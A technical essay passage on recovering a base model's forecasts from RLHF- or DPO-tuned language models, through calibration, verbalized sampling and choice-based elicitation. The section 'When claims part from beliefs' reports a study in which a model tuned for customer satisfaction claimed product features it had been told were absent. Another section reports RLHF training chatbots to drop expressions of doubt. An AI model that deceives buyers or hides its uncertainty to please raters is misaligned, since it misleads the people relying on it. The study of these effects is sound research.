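| Candidate base model | "Dog", "cat", "rabbit" | Rewards that would explain the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| The true one | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0.90, 0.50 |
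| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 0.83, 0.32 |
| The true one reversed | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 1, 0.72, 0.14 |
| The tuned model itself | 0.844, 0.155, 0.001 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the last row the raters had no preference, and the base model already answered "dog" 84% of the time. Likewise, a model that nearly always answers "heads" may have started with a 70% forecast and been tuned by raters who wanted correct guesses, or started with a 50% forecast and been tuned by raters who liked the word "heads". More samples or more precise probabilities would not help distinguish these cases.

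The equation for r(y) is well known from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), where it turns a tuned model into a reward model, given a fixed and known base model. If the base model is unknown, the same equation gives a matching reward for every guess at it. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) covers the case of a uniform base model and proves that β ln p(y) alone can represent every class of equivalent rewards. Splitting answers into tokens doesn't help identify the base model either, because *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a token-by-token version of the identity for any base model that gives every token some probability.

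Someone who wants to separate prediction from preference therefore needs another source of information. It need not be the reward itself. Suppose a developer tunes the same base model twice on the same rewards, with weights β₁ and β₂. At each optimum, β ln p(y) equals β ln b(y) + r(y) plus a constant. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward:

ln b(y) = [β₁ ln p₁(y) − β₂ ln p₂(y)]/(β₁ − β₂) + constant.

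The tuned odds of "dog" against "cat" were 5.44 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 297 to 1 at β = 0.02. The formula gives 5.44^1.25/297^0.25 = 2, which matches the original odds of 2 to 1. It requires the ratio of the two β values but not the values themselves, and both models must have reached their optimum.

### When a temperature is enough

An outsider can also recover the original probabilities without the rewards if equally good answers differ in reward only because raters prefer familiar text. In that case, tuning raises the base probabilities to some power γ, so dividing the tuned log probabilities by γ and rescaling restores the original distribution. This is the same as applying a temperature of γ. With γ = 2, the tuned probabilities in the pet example were 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022. Their square roots are 0.885, 0.442 and 0.147, which rescale to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

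Applying a temperature also works for the coin whose raters preferred correct guesses, because the rewards there followed the base model's odds. Tuning at β = 0.1 raised these odds to the eleventh power, so a temperature of 11 restores the 70/30 forecast. It would also restore a 60/40 forecast for another coin.

The method fails when rewards don't follow the base probabilities in this way. In the original pet example at β = 0.1, a temperature of 2.44 restores the 2-to-1 odds of "dog" against "cat", but puts "rabbit" at 4% instead of 10%.

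In what they describe as a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues applied a single temperature to an RLHF model trained to be helpful and harmless. A temperature of 2.5, which turns 97% in a two-way choice into 80%, largely repaired the model's calibration on three evaluations. They also point to earlier tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models had scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. Both results suggest that this particular training had mostly sharpened the base distribution. This may be because the reward model was uncertain about the same questions as the base model, as in the coin example. But a calibration curve averages over many questions, so it can look right even if the probabilities for individual questions are wrong.

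They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix. A change in the ranking of answers is one such distortion. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of a model's scores that never changes its top answer. It therefore preserves accuracy, but it can't restore the base model's top answer once tuning has ranked another above it. They also discuss an older theorem that, of all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest to the starting distribution in KL divergence. Here the starting distribution is the tuned model's, so raising the temperature adds uncertainty while keeping the result as close as possible to what tuning produced.

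### One-token answers and long texts

Kadavath and colleagues labelled the options with letters, so each answer was a single token. For longer answers, applying a temperature to each token is not the same as applying it to the whole text. Suppose a base model answers "Dog" half the time, and "A cat" and "A rabbit" a quarter of the time each. Tuning squares the probabilities of whole answers and rescales them to sum to 1, so 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 become 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167.

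Applying a temperature of 2 to whole answers restores the original values. Applying it to single tokens instead changes the probabilities of "Dog" and "A" from 0.667 and 0.333 to 0.586 and 0.414, so "cat" and "rabbit" get 0.207 each. In a two-token example by Mattei and Loureiro, raising the temperature of each token can even lower the entropy of the whole text.

Tempering whole texts properly requires a sum over every possible text. For texts of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that sum has 10⁵⁰⁰ terms. The sum cancels out if we only want the odds between two particular texts, but we need it to find the probability that an answer means "heads" in any wording.

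Adjusting the temperature also does little for the decision token of a model that reasons before answering. That token is nearly always close to certain, so a higher temperature mostly lowers confidence on all questions alike.

### Repairs that use labelled answers

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) let the temperature vary from token to token. They train a small extra network to predict the temperature from the tuned model's hidden state, the internal vector from which the model computes its next-token scores. The training data are instructions with answers written by GPT-4. Training favours higher confidence when the tuned model's top token matches the example answer, and pushes the probabilities towards uniform when it doesn't.

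For Llama-2-7b-Chat on the MMLU exam, this lowered the ECE from 0.298 to 0.125, while fitting a single temperature to the same data lowered it only to 0.270. The extra network was trained without any MMLU answers. It may have found signs of doubt in the hidden states, but it may also have learned that tokens containing an answer need a higher temperature than connecting words. The amount of doubt also depended on the weight given to the uniform target, and raising that weight from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered the ECE from 0.197 to 0.113. The repaired probabilities therefore combine the model's ranking of the tokens with a level of confidence that the researchers partly chose. The method is not behavioural extraction, because it reads hidden states.

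*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) retrains the tuned model itself on 3,000 exam questions with known answers. Across four models tuned by RLHF or DPO, the ECE fell from 14–20% to 2–7%. The table shows one of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model tuned by DPO. The familiar exams are the three that supplied the training questions, but the model was tested on other questions from those exams.

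| | ECE, familiar exams | Accuracy, familiar exams (%) | ECE, new exam | Accuracy, new exam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 0.195 | 62.3 | 0.121 | 78.1 |
| One temperature | 0.113 | 62.3 | 0.068 | 78.1 |
| Retrained on answers | 0.024 | 64.1 | 0.069 | 80.0 |
| Retrained on questions and answers, with an ECE penalty | 0.090 | 83.4 | 0.081 | 79.9 |

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between the last two rows with two regimes, separated by a critical accuracy, the highest that a perfectly calibrated model can reach. Below it, in the "calibratable" regime, training can remove the calibration error without lowering accuracy. Above it, in the "non-calibratable" regime, some calibration error must remain.

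The critical accuracy is hard to defend as a strict limit, because a model that is right 83% of the time could state 83% confidence in every answer, and the ECE of its chosen answers would be zero. The regimes are more convincing as a description of this kind of training, in which raising accuracy tends to worsen calibration somewhat.

Retraining gives the model at least some new beliefs. When it was trained on questions as well as answers, accuracy rose by 21 points on the familiar exams but only 2 on the new one, so it had mostly learned about the familiar exams. Training on answers alone barely changed accuracy and may have drawn on doubts the model already had. But the labels also taught it how confident to be, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. On the new exam, a single temperature did as well as retraining for this model and slightly better for another, but much worse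 for the remaining two.

### Repairs that use a base model

In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a base model in place of the labels. They give the base and tuned models the same multiple-choice questions and choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's. They use only questions on which both models choose the same option, because otherwise the base model's confidence is about a different answer. For example, if there are two options and the base model gives 30% to the one the tuned model prefers, no temperature can bring the tuned model's probability for that option below 50%, so such questions push the fitted temperature towards infinity.

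On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the method lowered the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%, using Google's Gemma-3-12B as the base model instead of GPT-4o's own. With base models from two other companies, the ECE was nearly as low, at 7.8% and 8.0%. These results are strong evidence that the method doesn't recover the probabilities GPT-4o had before tuning. It keeps GPT-4o's ranking of the options and uses the other base model only to set the temperature.

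That number is easy to borrow because two models that give the same answer are right or wrong together. If the base model is calibrated, its confidence is a reasonable estimate of the chance that GPT-4o is right too. (It is probably a little low, since agreement with a stronger model is itself evidence that the answer is right.)

Luo and colleagues also tested the method after successive stages of training, which is relevant to the warning about heavier reinforcement learning. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same exam, the ECE was 14.9% after SFT, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after further reinforcement learning. Fitting a single temperature reduced these to 4.6%, 5.4% and 6.0%. The error left after fitting rose slightly with each stage, but the fitting still removed most of the original error.

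But the right temperature can differ between kinds of questions. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature to labelled answers from one dataset and applied it to others. For a tuned Llama 3.1 model, the ECE was on average 0.089 higher than with a temperature fitted to the dataset being tested. A temperature of 2.5 may therefore have worked on three evaluations partly by luck.

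A follow-up suggests when a borrowed temperature can reveal something about the tuned model. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a base and a tuned Llama 3.1 model layer by layer. When the two models chose the same answer, their intermediate predictions were nearly the same and the tuned model's final confidence was merely higher, so lowering that confidence plausibly undoes a change of scale. When they chose different answers, their predictions split sharply at a middle layer. The tuned model had then reached its answer in a different way, so the base model's confidence gives little information about that answer.

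Tan and colleagues offer two ways to estimate confidence using the tuned model's base model. The simpler one gives the base model the tuned model's answer and averages the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. For the Llama model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this lowered the ECE from 0.173 to 0.031. But this method requires access to the base model and reads the probabilities directly from it, so it doesn't recover them from the tuned model.

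The other, more informative way is to fit a linear map from the tuned model's final hidden states to the base model's, then use the base model's output layer to turn the result into probabilities. Tan and colleagues did this and got an ECE of 0.039 on TriviaQA, and the map worked about as well on datasets it was not fitted to. They conclude that tuning does not entirely erase the information needed for calibration. The transfer to new questions supports this, since a single matrix could hardly have stored the base model's confidence on questions outside the fitting data. The map could still be lowering confidence in general, and a low ECE doesn't rule that out. Ruling it out would require comparing the mapped and base confidences question by question.

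Base models are not always a good reference. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) found that confidence derived from a base model was poorly calibrated in its tests of reasoning models.

Model merging averages the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with those of the tuned model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found mixtures that were more accurate than either original model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a mixture of 70% tuned and 30% base Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. On SimBench, which tests predictions of how groups of people respond, the best mixture of a base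 and a tuned Gemma model scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the tuned one.

These results are impressive for a method that requires no training, but they describe a third model rather than the base model. If the log probabilities of whole answers were mixed, with a share λ from the tuned model and the rest from the base model, the resulting distribution would be proportional to b(y) exp(λr(y)/β), the optimum for a KL weight of β/λ. Averaging the networks' weights isn't guaranteed to produce this distribution. It also requires the base model's weights, and someone who has those can run the base model instead of reconstructing its forecast.

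### What samples and interfaces can show

Someone who can only collect a tuned model's answers can still improve its confidence scores. Zollo and colleagues sample two responses to each of many questions, record whether they agree, and group the results by confidence score. Suppose a model's token probabilities give a score of about 0.97 on 200 questions, and the two responses agree on 140 of them. A score of 0.97 then becomes a confidence of 70%. One pair gives little information about a single question, but the average over the group is an unbiased estimate of how often the model repeats its answer. After this fitting, each new question needs only one response.

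This repair uses only the tuned model, without labels or the base model. It measures how consistently the tuned model answers rather than what the base model predicted. Still, Zollo and colleagues found that calibration against correct answers improved substantially across nine reasoning models.

We can learn very little about rare answers from samples. If an answer never appears in N independent samples, we can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 3/N, because (1 − 3/N)^N is close to e⁻³, or 0.05. A thousand samples without "rabbit" therefore put its tuned probability below 0.3%, while the true value at β = 0.02 is about 2 in a trillion. The correction for "rabbit" at this β is a factor of e²⁵, or 72 billion, so a bound of 0.3% doesn't limit its base probability at all.

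The log probability of an answer with a probability of 2.3 in a trillion is −26.8, which an interface could print as easily as any other number. Rounded to one decimal, the three tuned log probabilities are 0.0, −5.7 and −26.8. Adding the corrections of 0, 5 and 25 gives 0.0, −0.7 and −1.8, which convert back to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Rounding the probabilities themselves to three decimals gives 0.997, 0.003 and 0.000. The same corrections then yield 0.69, 0.31 and 0, because they can't recover the probability of "rabbit" once it has been rounded to zero.

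An interface that lists only the most likely tokens hides "rabbit" too, but it may let users add a constant to the scores of chosen tokens, as Nori and colleagues did with GPT-4's answer letters. Adding 27 to the score of "rabbit" would make it appear in about 55% of samples, and a thousand samples would then measure its odds against "dog" quite accurately. Subtracting 27 from the logarithm of those odds gives the logarithm of the tuned odds, but recovering the base model's 10% also requires knowing the rewards.

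## Can a tuned model describe a distribution it no longer samples from?

Undoing the tuning mathematically requires either the rewards or a base model, and an outsider usually has neither. But anyone can ask a chatbot to describe a distribution. A model that always answers "dog" when asked to name a pet may still be able to write that people answer "dog" 60% of the time, "cat" 30% and "rabbit" 10%.

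### The most likely reply to a different request

*Verbalized Sampling* turns this idea into a short prompt. The user asks for, say, five responses, each with a numerical probability, and tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution. In a variant, the user asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10, which produces more unusual ones. The user doesn't need access to token probabilities.

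A tuned model might still be able to describe a distribution it no longer samples from, because its most likely reply depends on the request. Under typicality bias, tuning raises the base probabilities of equally good replies to some power γ. If γ is large, the tuned model nearly always gives the reply with the highest base probability. A request for one joke about coffee then usually gets the same joke, but a request for five jokes with their probabilities gets a list, and the listed probabilities can approximate the distribution that the base model learned.

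Suppose the base model, when asked for pets with probabilities, writes "dog 60%, cat 30%, rabbit 10%" in 2% of its replies and each other list in at most 1%. With γ = 11, the odds of the first list over the next most common one grow from at least 2:1 to at least 2,048:1. The tuned model then gives the first list almost every time, but that list still describes a spread-out distribution.

The Tulu 3 checkpoints, which share one base model, provide some evidence that a tuned model can describe a distribution it no longer samples from. On a poetry task, the variety of ordinary answers fell from 20.8% after SFT to 10.8% after DPO, compared with 45.4% for the base model. With verbalized sampling, variety stayed around 30% throughout.

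The argument doesn't guarantee that the numbers are right, though. The most likely list is the one a writer would most probably produce, and its numbers may not match the base model's own probabilities. If people who write about coins nearly always give heads a 50% chance, a collapsed model will output 50% even if the base model's probability of heads for this coin was 70%.

### Fifty states

*Verbalized Sampling* tested the stated probabilities most directly by asking two models for all possible answers to "Name a US state", with a probability for each, and averaging ten replies. It compared the averages with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. As baselines, the models also wrote plain lists of states and gave 500 single answers.

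| KL divergence between the answers and web frequencies | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 14.9 | 16.2 |
| Plain lists | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Stated probabilities | 0.132 | 0.122 |

The plain lists gave every state the same weight, so 0.438 is the distance between the web frequencies and a uniform distribution. The stated probabilities reduced that distance by about 70%, so they contain information about which states are mentioned more often. The values for single answers are hard to interpret because the divergence is infinite if a model never gives an answer that the reference contains. A value of 15 presumably depends on the small number substituted for zero.

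A divergence of 0.13 is not tiny either. Assuming natural logarithms, it is about the divergence that results from forecasting a 45% chance of heads for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

The choice of reference distribution is a larger problem than the size of the error. Web pages also mention Washington as a city and a president, and Georgia as a country, so counts of state names don't show how a base model would answer the question. The paper calls the counts a proxy and the experiment a proof of concept. A model could also produce good numbers from the general fact that California and Texas are large and famous, even if it retained nothing of its earlier output distribution.

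Separating these explanations would require the tuned model's own base model and a question about the world that the base model gets wrong. The color of bananas would be a good candidate, because language models tend to describe them as green. If the tuned model answered that a banana is most likely yellow, the answer would reflect information about fruit, whereas an answer that the next word is most likely "green" would be a text prediction.

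The probabilities a model states also seem to depend on how many answers the prompt requests. An illustration in an earlier version of *Verbalized Sampling* shows California at 25%, Alaska at 17%, Maine at 15%, Vermont at 12% and South Dakota at 11%. That leaves 20% for the other 45 states. The model appears to have divided most of the probability among the first few states it listed, so these numbers can't be read as shares of the whole distribution.

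### Plain lists do about as well for variety

Most tests of verbalized sampling count the answers without using the stated probabilities. One such test collected 100 answers to each of 40 questions that had at least 20 correct answers. Averaged over eight models, asking for one answer per reply produced 10% of the correct answers, asking for a plain list of 20 produced 64%, and verbalized sampling, also with 20 answers per reply, produced 67%.

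In the earlier version, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 of the 100 times it was asked for a single US state, and it named only one other state. With verbalized sampling, "California" appeared five times and the answers covered 20 states. Assuming no reply repeated a state, five replies of 20 states each can produce those totals only if every reply listed the same 20. The model had collapsed onto one list, as the theory predicts. Counting answers would then give each of those 20 states a probability of 5% and the other 30 zero, so any information about the odds has to come from the probabilities the model stated.

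A test with dice has a similar limitation. The models simulated 600 rolls of a fair die, and the divergence from uniform fell from 0.926 for single rolls to 0.058 for plain lists of five and 0.027 with verbalized sampling. But a list of five different numbers out of six is almost uniform by construction, so a loaded die would be a harder test. West and Potts found that tuned models also avoided repeats when they wrote sequences of random numbers.

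The stated probabilities also did little to identify correct answers. On 300 factual questions with five candidate answers each, the candidate with the highest stated probability was right 32.9% of the time. In lists without probabilities, the first candidate was right 31.3% of the time.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for all possible answers. It used closed questions, which have a fixed set of correct answers, and open questions, where it scored both the number of distinct answers and their quality. It also tested placing the instructions in the user's message or in the system prompt, a separate set of standing instructions. The table shows coverage after 100 answers, as a percentage of the best possible score.

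| Model and place of the instructions | Closed, plain list | Closed, with probabilities | Open, plain list | Open, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, user's message | 92.4 | 93.8 | 16.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 83.0 | 89.3 | 14.9 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 92.8 | 87.2 | 16.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 76.3 | 77.6 | 11.05 | 11.12 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that verbalized sampling does about as well as the plain request for a list, or worse. That is fair overall, but the result depends on where the prompt is placed. Verbalized sampling won all four comparisons when the instructions were in the system prompt, as first proposed. Both methods generally did better with the instructions in the user's message, where the plain request won three of the four comparisons.

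This is good evidence that asking for probabilities isn't what makes the answers varied. It doesn't show whether the probabilities are accurate, which is what matters for behavioural extraction. A plain list can't replace the probabilities because it contains no numbers.

### Stating 70% is easier than sampling at 70%

A model can state that a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads by putting a high probability on the token "70", but to sample at that rate it has to put a probability of 0.7 on "heads" and 0.3 on "tails". Tuning that sharpens every choice can therefore destroy the model's ability to sample from a distribution while leaving its ability to describe it intact. Sharpening the 70/30 coin at γ = 11 leaves almost no chance of "tails". If the base model assigns "70" twice the probability of "60" when writing the percentage, the same sharpening makes the tuned model write "70" more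 reliably.

Recent models still have trouble with sampling. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) reported in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. They found two separate faults in the token probabilities of the 14 language models they studied. The models put most of the probability on a few of the valid tokens, and the remaining valid tokens are mixed with invalid ones further down the ranking.

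They identified valid tokens by forcing the model to continue with each candidate token, letting it finish the text with its most likely tokens, and having another model judge the result. Valid and invalid tokens are interleaved in the model's ranking, so raising the temperature moves much of the probability to invalid tokens, and any cutoff that removes those also removes valid ones. These losses multiply over a text. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 1% of the valid texts remain reachable. Larger models ranked valid tokens only slightly better.

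This work is about variety rather than how well outputs match a stated distribution, and not all of it applies to forecasts. If a prompt offers only "heads" and "tails", discarding every other token removes the invalid answers but not the excessive concentration on one of the two options.

A simple workaround is to have the model state the probabilities and a program sample from them. *Verbalized Sampling* tried this in simulated conversations in which a model played a person being asked to donate to a charity. It compared the simulated donations with real ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Across nine models, the average gap was 0.390 with ordinary prompting and 0.246 when a program chose each reply from five candidates according to their stated probabilities.

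However, the gap was smaller still, at 0.198, when the model decided how many candidates to offer and the program ignored the probabilities and chose uniformly. The two arrangements also differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the probabilities were useless, but there is no sign that they helped. Although the overall spread of donations became more realistic, predictions of what each person would give barely improved. The average error for individual conversations fell from 0.649 to 0.628 in one arrangement and 0.625 in the other.

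### Confidence in words

A model can also state how likely its own answer is to be right, which is a credence rather than a forecast of text. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues reported that the confidence ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated in words was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error on three sets of questions.

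Later work is broadly consistent with this, but it also shows that calibration depends heavily on training. In the Qwen3 comparison, tuning made stated confidence better calibrated and token confidence worse. Damani and colleagues got well-calibrated stated confidence only when they added a Brier penalty to the reward. A stated confidence is an output like any other, so training can calibrate it if the reward depends on its accuracy. A well-calibrated number may therefore be something the model learned during tuning, and it needn't match any probability in the base model.

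Most users don't ask for a number, and the words chatbots choose on their own are less informative. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine chatbots from 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt. Prompts that asked for such expressions raised this to 65%. Across all prompts, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt.

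Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt and 25% for guessing. The wording therefore helped show which answers were more likely to be right, but the expressions of certainty were overconfident. In a separate experiment, people relied on plain answers, which expressed neither certainty nor doubt, nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty, so a chatbot can mislead people just by leaving out its doubts.

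Zhou and colleagues compared base models, tuned models, reward models and the human ratings used in training, and identified RLHF as a major cause of the overconfidence. The raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. A reward model that learns this bias will score a hedged answer below a plain one, which trains the language model to drop the hedge whether or not it is uncertain.

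The ratio formula shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose that hedging lowers the reward by 0.3 and β is 0.1. Tuning then divides the odds of a hedge by e³, or about 20. If the base model hedges on a question 50% of the time, the tuned model hedges 5% of the time. A base rate of 90% falls to 31%, and a base rate of 10% falls to 0.6%. If the penalty is the same for every question, tuning preserves the ranking of questions by how often the model hedges. Token probabilities or many samples could reveal that ranking, but a single confident answer reveals very little.

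### When claims part from beliefs

A model that can report its beliefs may still not do so if training has rewarded a different report. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In each scenario, a model helped a buyer who wanted a product with a certain feature, such as 5G. The model was told that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or nothing about it, with 1,200 scenarios for each case. The RLHF version of the model had learned to maximize the buyer's immediate satisfaction.

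| Information given to Llama-3-8b | Claims the feature, before RLHF (%) | After (%) | Denies the feature, before RLHF (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| None | 20.9 | 84.5 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 61.9 | 25.8 |

Liang and colleagues estimated the model's "belief" by asking about the feature in a multiple-choice format and reading the probability of the first token. They compared this probability, p, with the claim in the model's ordinary answer, y, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and y. An index of 0 means that claims and beliefs are perfectly correlated, either positively or negatively (which would be systematic lying), and an index of 1 means that they are uncorrelated.

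Suppose that a model has a belief of 0.9 in half of a set of statements and 0.1 in the other half. If it claims the first half and denies the second, r is 1 and the index is 0. Now suppose that training leaves its beliefs alone but makes it claim 80% of the doubtful statements too. The average belief is 0.544 for the statements it claims and 0.1 for those it denies. The standard deviation of the beliefs is 0.4, and the model claims 90% of all statements, so

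r = [(0.544 − 0.1)/0.4] × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.33,

and the index rises to 0.67.

After RLHF, the model made many more positive claims, especially when its multiple-choice answers indicated a low belief in them. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. This is encouraging for behavioural extraction, since the multiple-choice answers still revealed information that the sales talk concealed.

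"Indifferent to the truth" is a little too strong a description of the claims. In the worked example, the model denies only statements it doubts, even though the index is high. The table shows something similar. With the three kinds of scenario equally common, positive claims were correct 73% of the time before RLHF and only 39% afterwards, while denials were correct 75% of the time before and 79% afterwards. Denials fell from 27% of answers to 11%, but because they remained reliable, an outsider who knew how the model had been trained could still learn a lot from a denial.

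The experiment used small models and a reward for pleasing customers, so the effect may differ in size in ordinary chatbots. It also tested yes-or-no claims rather than the stated probabilities that Yamin and colleagues examined in their clinical tests.

### Training one side of a dispute

Asking a different question works only if tuning has not also affected the answer to that question. The best evidence on whether it has comes from *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026), which trained models to take one side of a dispute and measured the effect on their grasp of the other.

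They used everyday dilemmas about six cultural values. Each dilemma offers two reasonable actions, one for each end of a scale, such as individualism against collectivism. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each scale, which makes 12 copies per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also used RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. For testing, they held out a third of the dilemmas on most topics and all the dilemmas about work and family.

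They asked about each test dilemma in three ways:

- By default, the prompt gave the dilemma and the two actions without mentioning any value.
- For steering, it described one of the values and told the model to answer accordingly.
- For recognition, it described one of the values and asked only which action expressed it.

A model passed a steering or recognition question only if it gave the right action the higher probability for both values. Each probability was an average over both orders of the actions, so a preference for the first option couldn't affect the result.

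Under SFT, the models began choosing the trained side by default on almost all test dilemmas early in the first pass through the data. They were easy to steer at first but became harder to steer as training went on, including on topics left out of training. A weaker KL penalty made this decline worse in both RLHF and DPO. When steering failed, the models chose the trained side regardless of the instruction.

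Such a model might understand the other side but refuse to take it, or it might no longer be able to tell which action the other side favours. Recognition declined at nearly the same rate as steering, and on most of the dilemmas where steering failed, the model also failed to recognize the action that side favoured. On a smaller group of dilemmas, it recognized the action but did not choose it when told to. Dierking and colleagues therefore attribute the failures mostly to a loss of ability and only in small part to refusal.

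They then took the final Llama copies, which scored near zero on both tests, and trained them on recognition questions with the correct answers for both values. After a small number of updates, recognition and steering both rose above 90% on test dilemmas, although this training included no steering prompts. The models largely kept their trained default.

This suggests that the information was still there but hard to reach. If training had destroyed what the model knew about collectivism, briefly retraining it on some dilemmas would be unlikely to restore that knowledge for others. The models' writing also supports this interpretation. When they had to respond in their own words, steering declined later, and some copies that no longer chose the opposing action could still argue for it, though they lost this ability too with more training.

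Random guessing would pass a quarter of the questions, while picking the same action whichever value the prompt describes would pass none. The near-zero scores therefore look more like a habit of choosing the trained action in any question with this format than uncertainty about the right match. The scores also hide smaller effects, because a pass requires the preferred action to change. A model that gives the trained action a probability of 99.9% under one instruction and 98% under the other fails, even though the instruction changed the odds by a factor of about 20. Token probabilities might show, before any retraining, that the model still distinguishes the two values.

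Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement in steering may be transfer between similar tasks, because the steering and recognition prompts have similar wording. They don't claim to have proved that failed recognition causes failed steering. The retraining also supplied correct answers, so a capable model could have learned the simple matching task quickly even if it had lost its earlier ability. Comparing the number of updates used in retraining with the number a model needs to learn an unfamiliar value scale would help settle whether the ability had been lost.

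Training on one kind of question impaired the models' answers to a neighbouring kind, so in verbalized sampling, a tuned model's description of a distribution could have the same bias as its ordinary answers. The poetry results suggest that descriptions can be less affected by this bias, but the experiments measured variety rather than accuracy.

Dierking and colleagues also propose training a model to express different views in proportions that the developer chooses. At the optimum, each view's share is proportional to

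(its share after ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (its target share)^α,

where α runs from 0 to 1 as the developer enforces the target more strictly. If ordinary RLHF gives one of two views 99% and the target is an even split, α = 0.5 brings that view down to 91%. In two preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a practical version of the method moved the mix of views closer to its target. This could teach a model to produce a required distribution, but the resulting frequencies would reflect the developer's target rather than the base model's probabilities.

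The recovery is also limited evidence about forecasts. In a recognition question, the prompt describes the value and the model only has to match it to one of two actions, while a forecast requires a number that the prompt doesn't supply. Recognition training left the default answers on the trained side, so it did not restore the model's earlier split between the two actions. Similarly, a model that always answers "heads" might learn to identify what someone betting on tails would answer and still be unable to state that the odds are 70 to 30.

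## Can a model that always gives the same answer still reveal probabilities through its choices?

A model that answers "heads" every time may be unable to state that the odds are 70 to 30, but it might still act on them. Suppose it can try to win a prize either by betting that the coin lands heads or by taking a ticket in a lottery with a known chance q of winning. A system that always takes the better option bets on the coin whenever its probability of heads is above q. If that probability is 70%, the system switches from the coin to the lottery as q rises past 70%, even though it still answers "heads" whenever it is asked "heads or tails?"

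Each answer can halve the range in which the probability lies. The system bets on the coin at q = 0.5, takes the lottery at 0.75, and bets on the coin at 0.625 and 0.6875. It then takes the lottery at 0.719 and 0.703, and bets on the coin at 0.695. After these seven answers, its probability of heads must lie between 0.695 and 0.703, a range 1/128 wide.

Ramsey's bets for money need an extra assumption about how much the bettor values money. Someone who has one dollar in total and values money logarithmically would pay only about 57 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. The lottery avoids this problem because the prize is the same either way.

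A system whose choice probabilities change gradually with q reveals more per question than a deterministic one. Suppose a model's log odds of betting on the coin are (0.7 − q)/0.1. It bets on the coin 88% of the time at q = 0.5 and 73% of the time at q = 0.6. These correspond to log odds of 2 and 1, and a straight line through the two points reaches zero at q = 0.7. Someone who can read the token probabilities and knows that the log odds are linear in q therefore needs only two questions to find this value. A deterministic system gives one bit per answer, so it takes seven questions to narrow the value to an interval of width 1/128.

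The switching point can also survive the sharpening that ruins a model's samples. If tuning multiplies all the log odds by ten, they become 20 and 10, and the line still reaches zero at 0.7. (A reward for the word "heads" would move the switching point, which is the confusion of reward with prediction that also affects token probabilities.)

### Goals that need no lottery

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a capable agent's choices are enough to infer the probabilities that govern its environment, without the lottery. This holds whatever the agent's design or training.

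Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. For example, if the agent is a robot in a room with a coin on a table, s could be standing at the table, a tossing the coin, and s′ the coin showing heads.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "press the red button now, then eventually go to the table and toss the coin, then see heads next", or several alternative sequences joined by "or". The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent picks each action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far, and it always picks the same action when both are the same.

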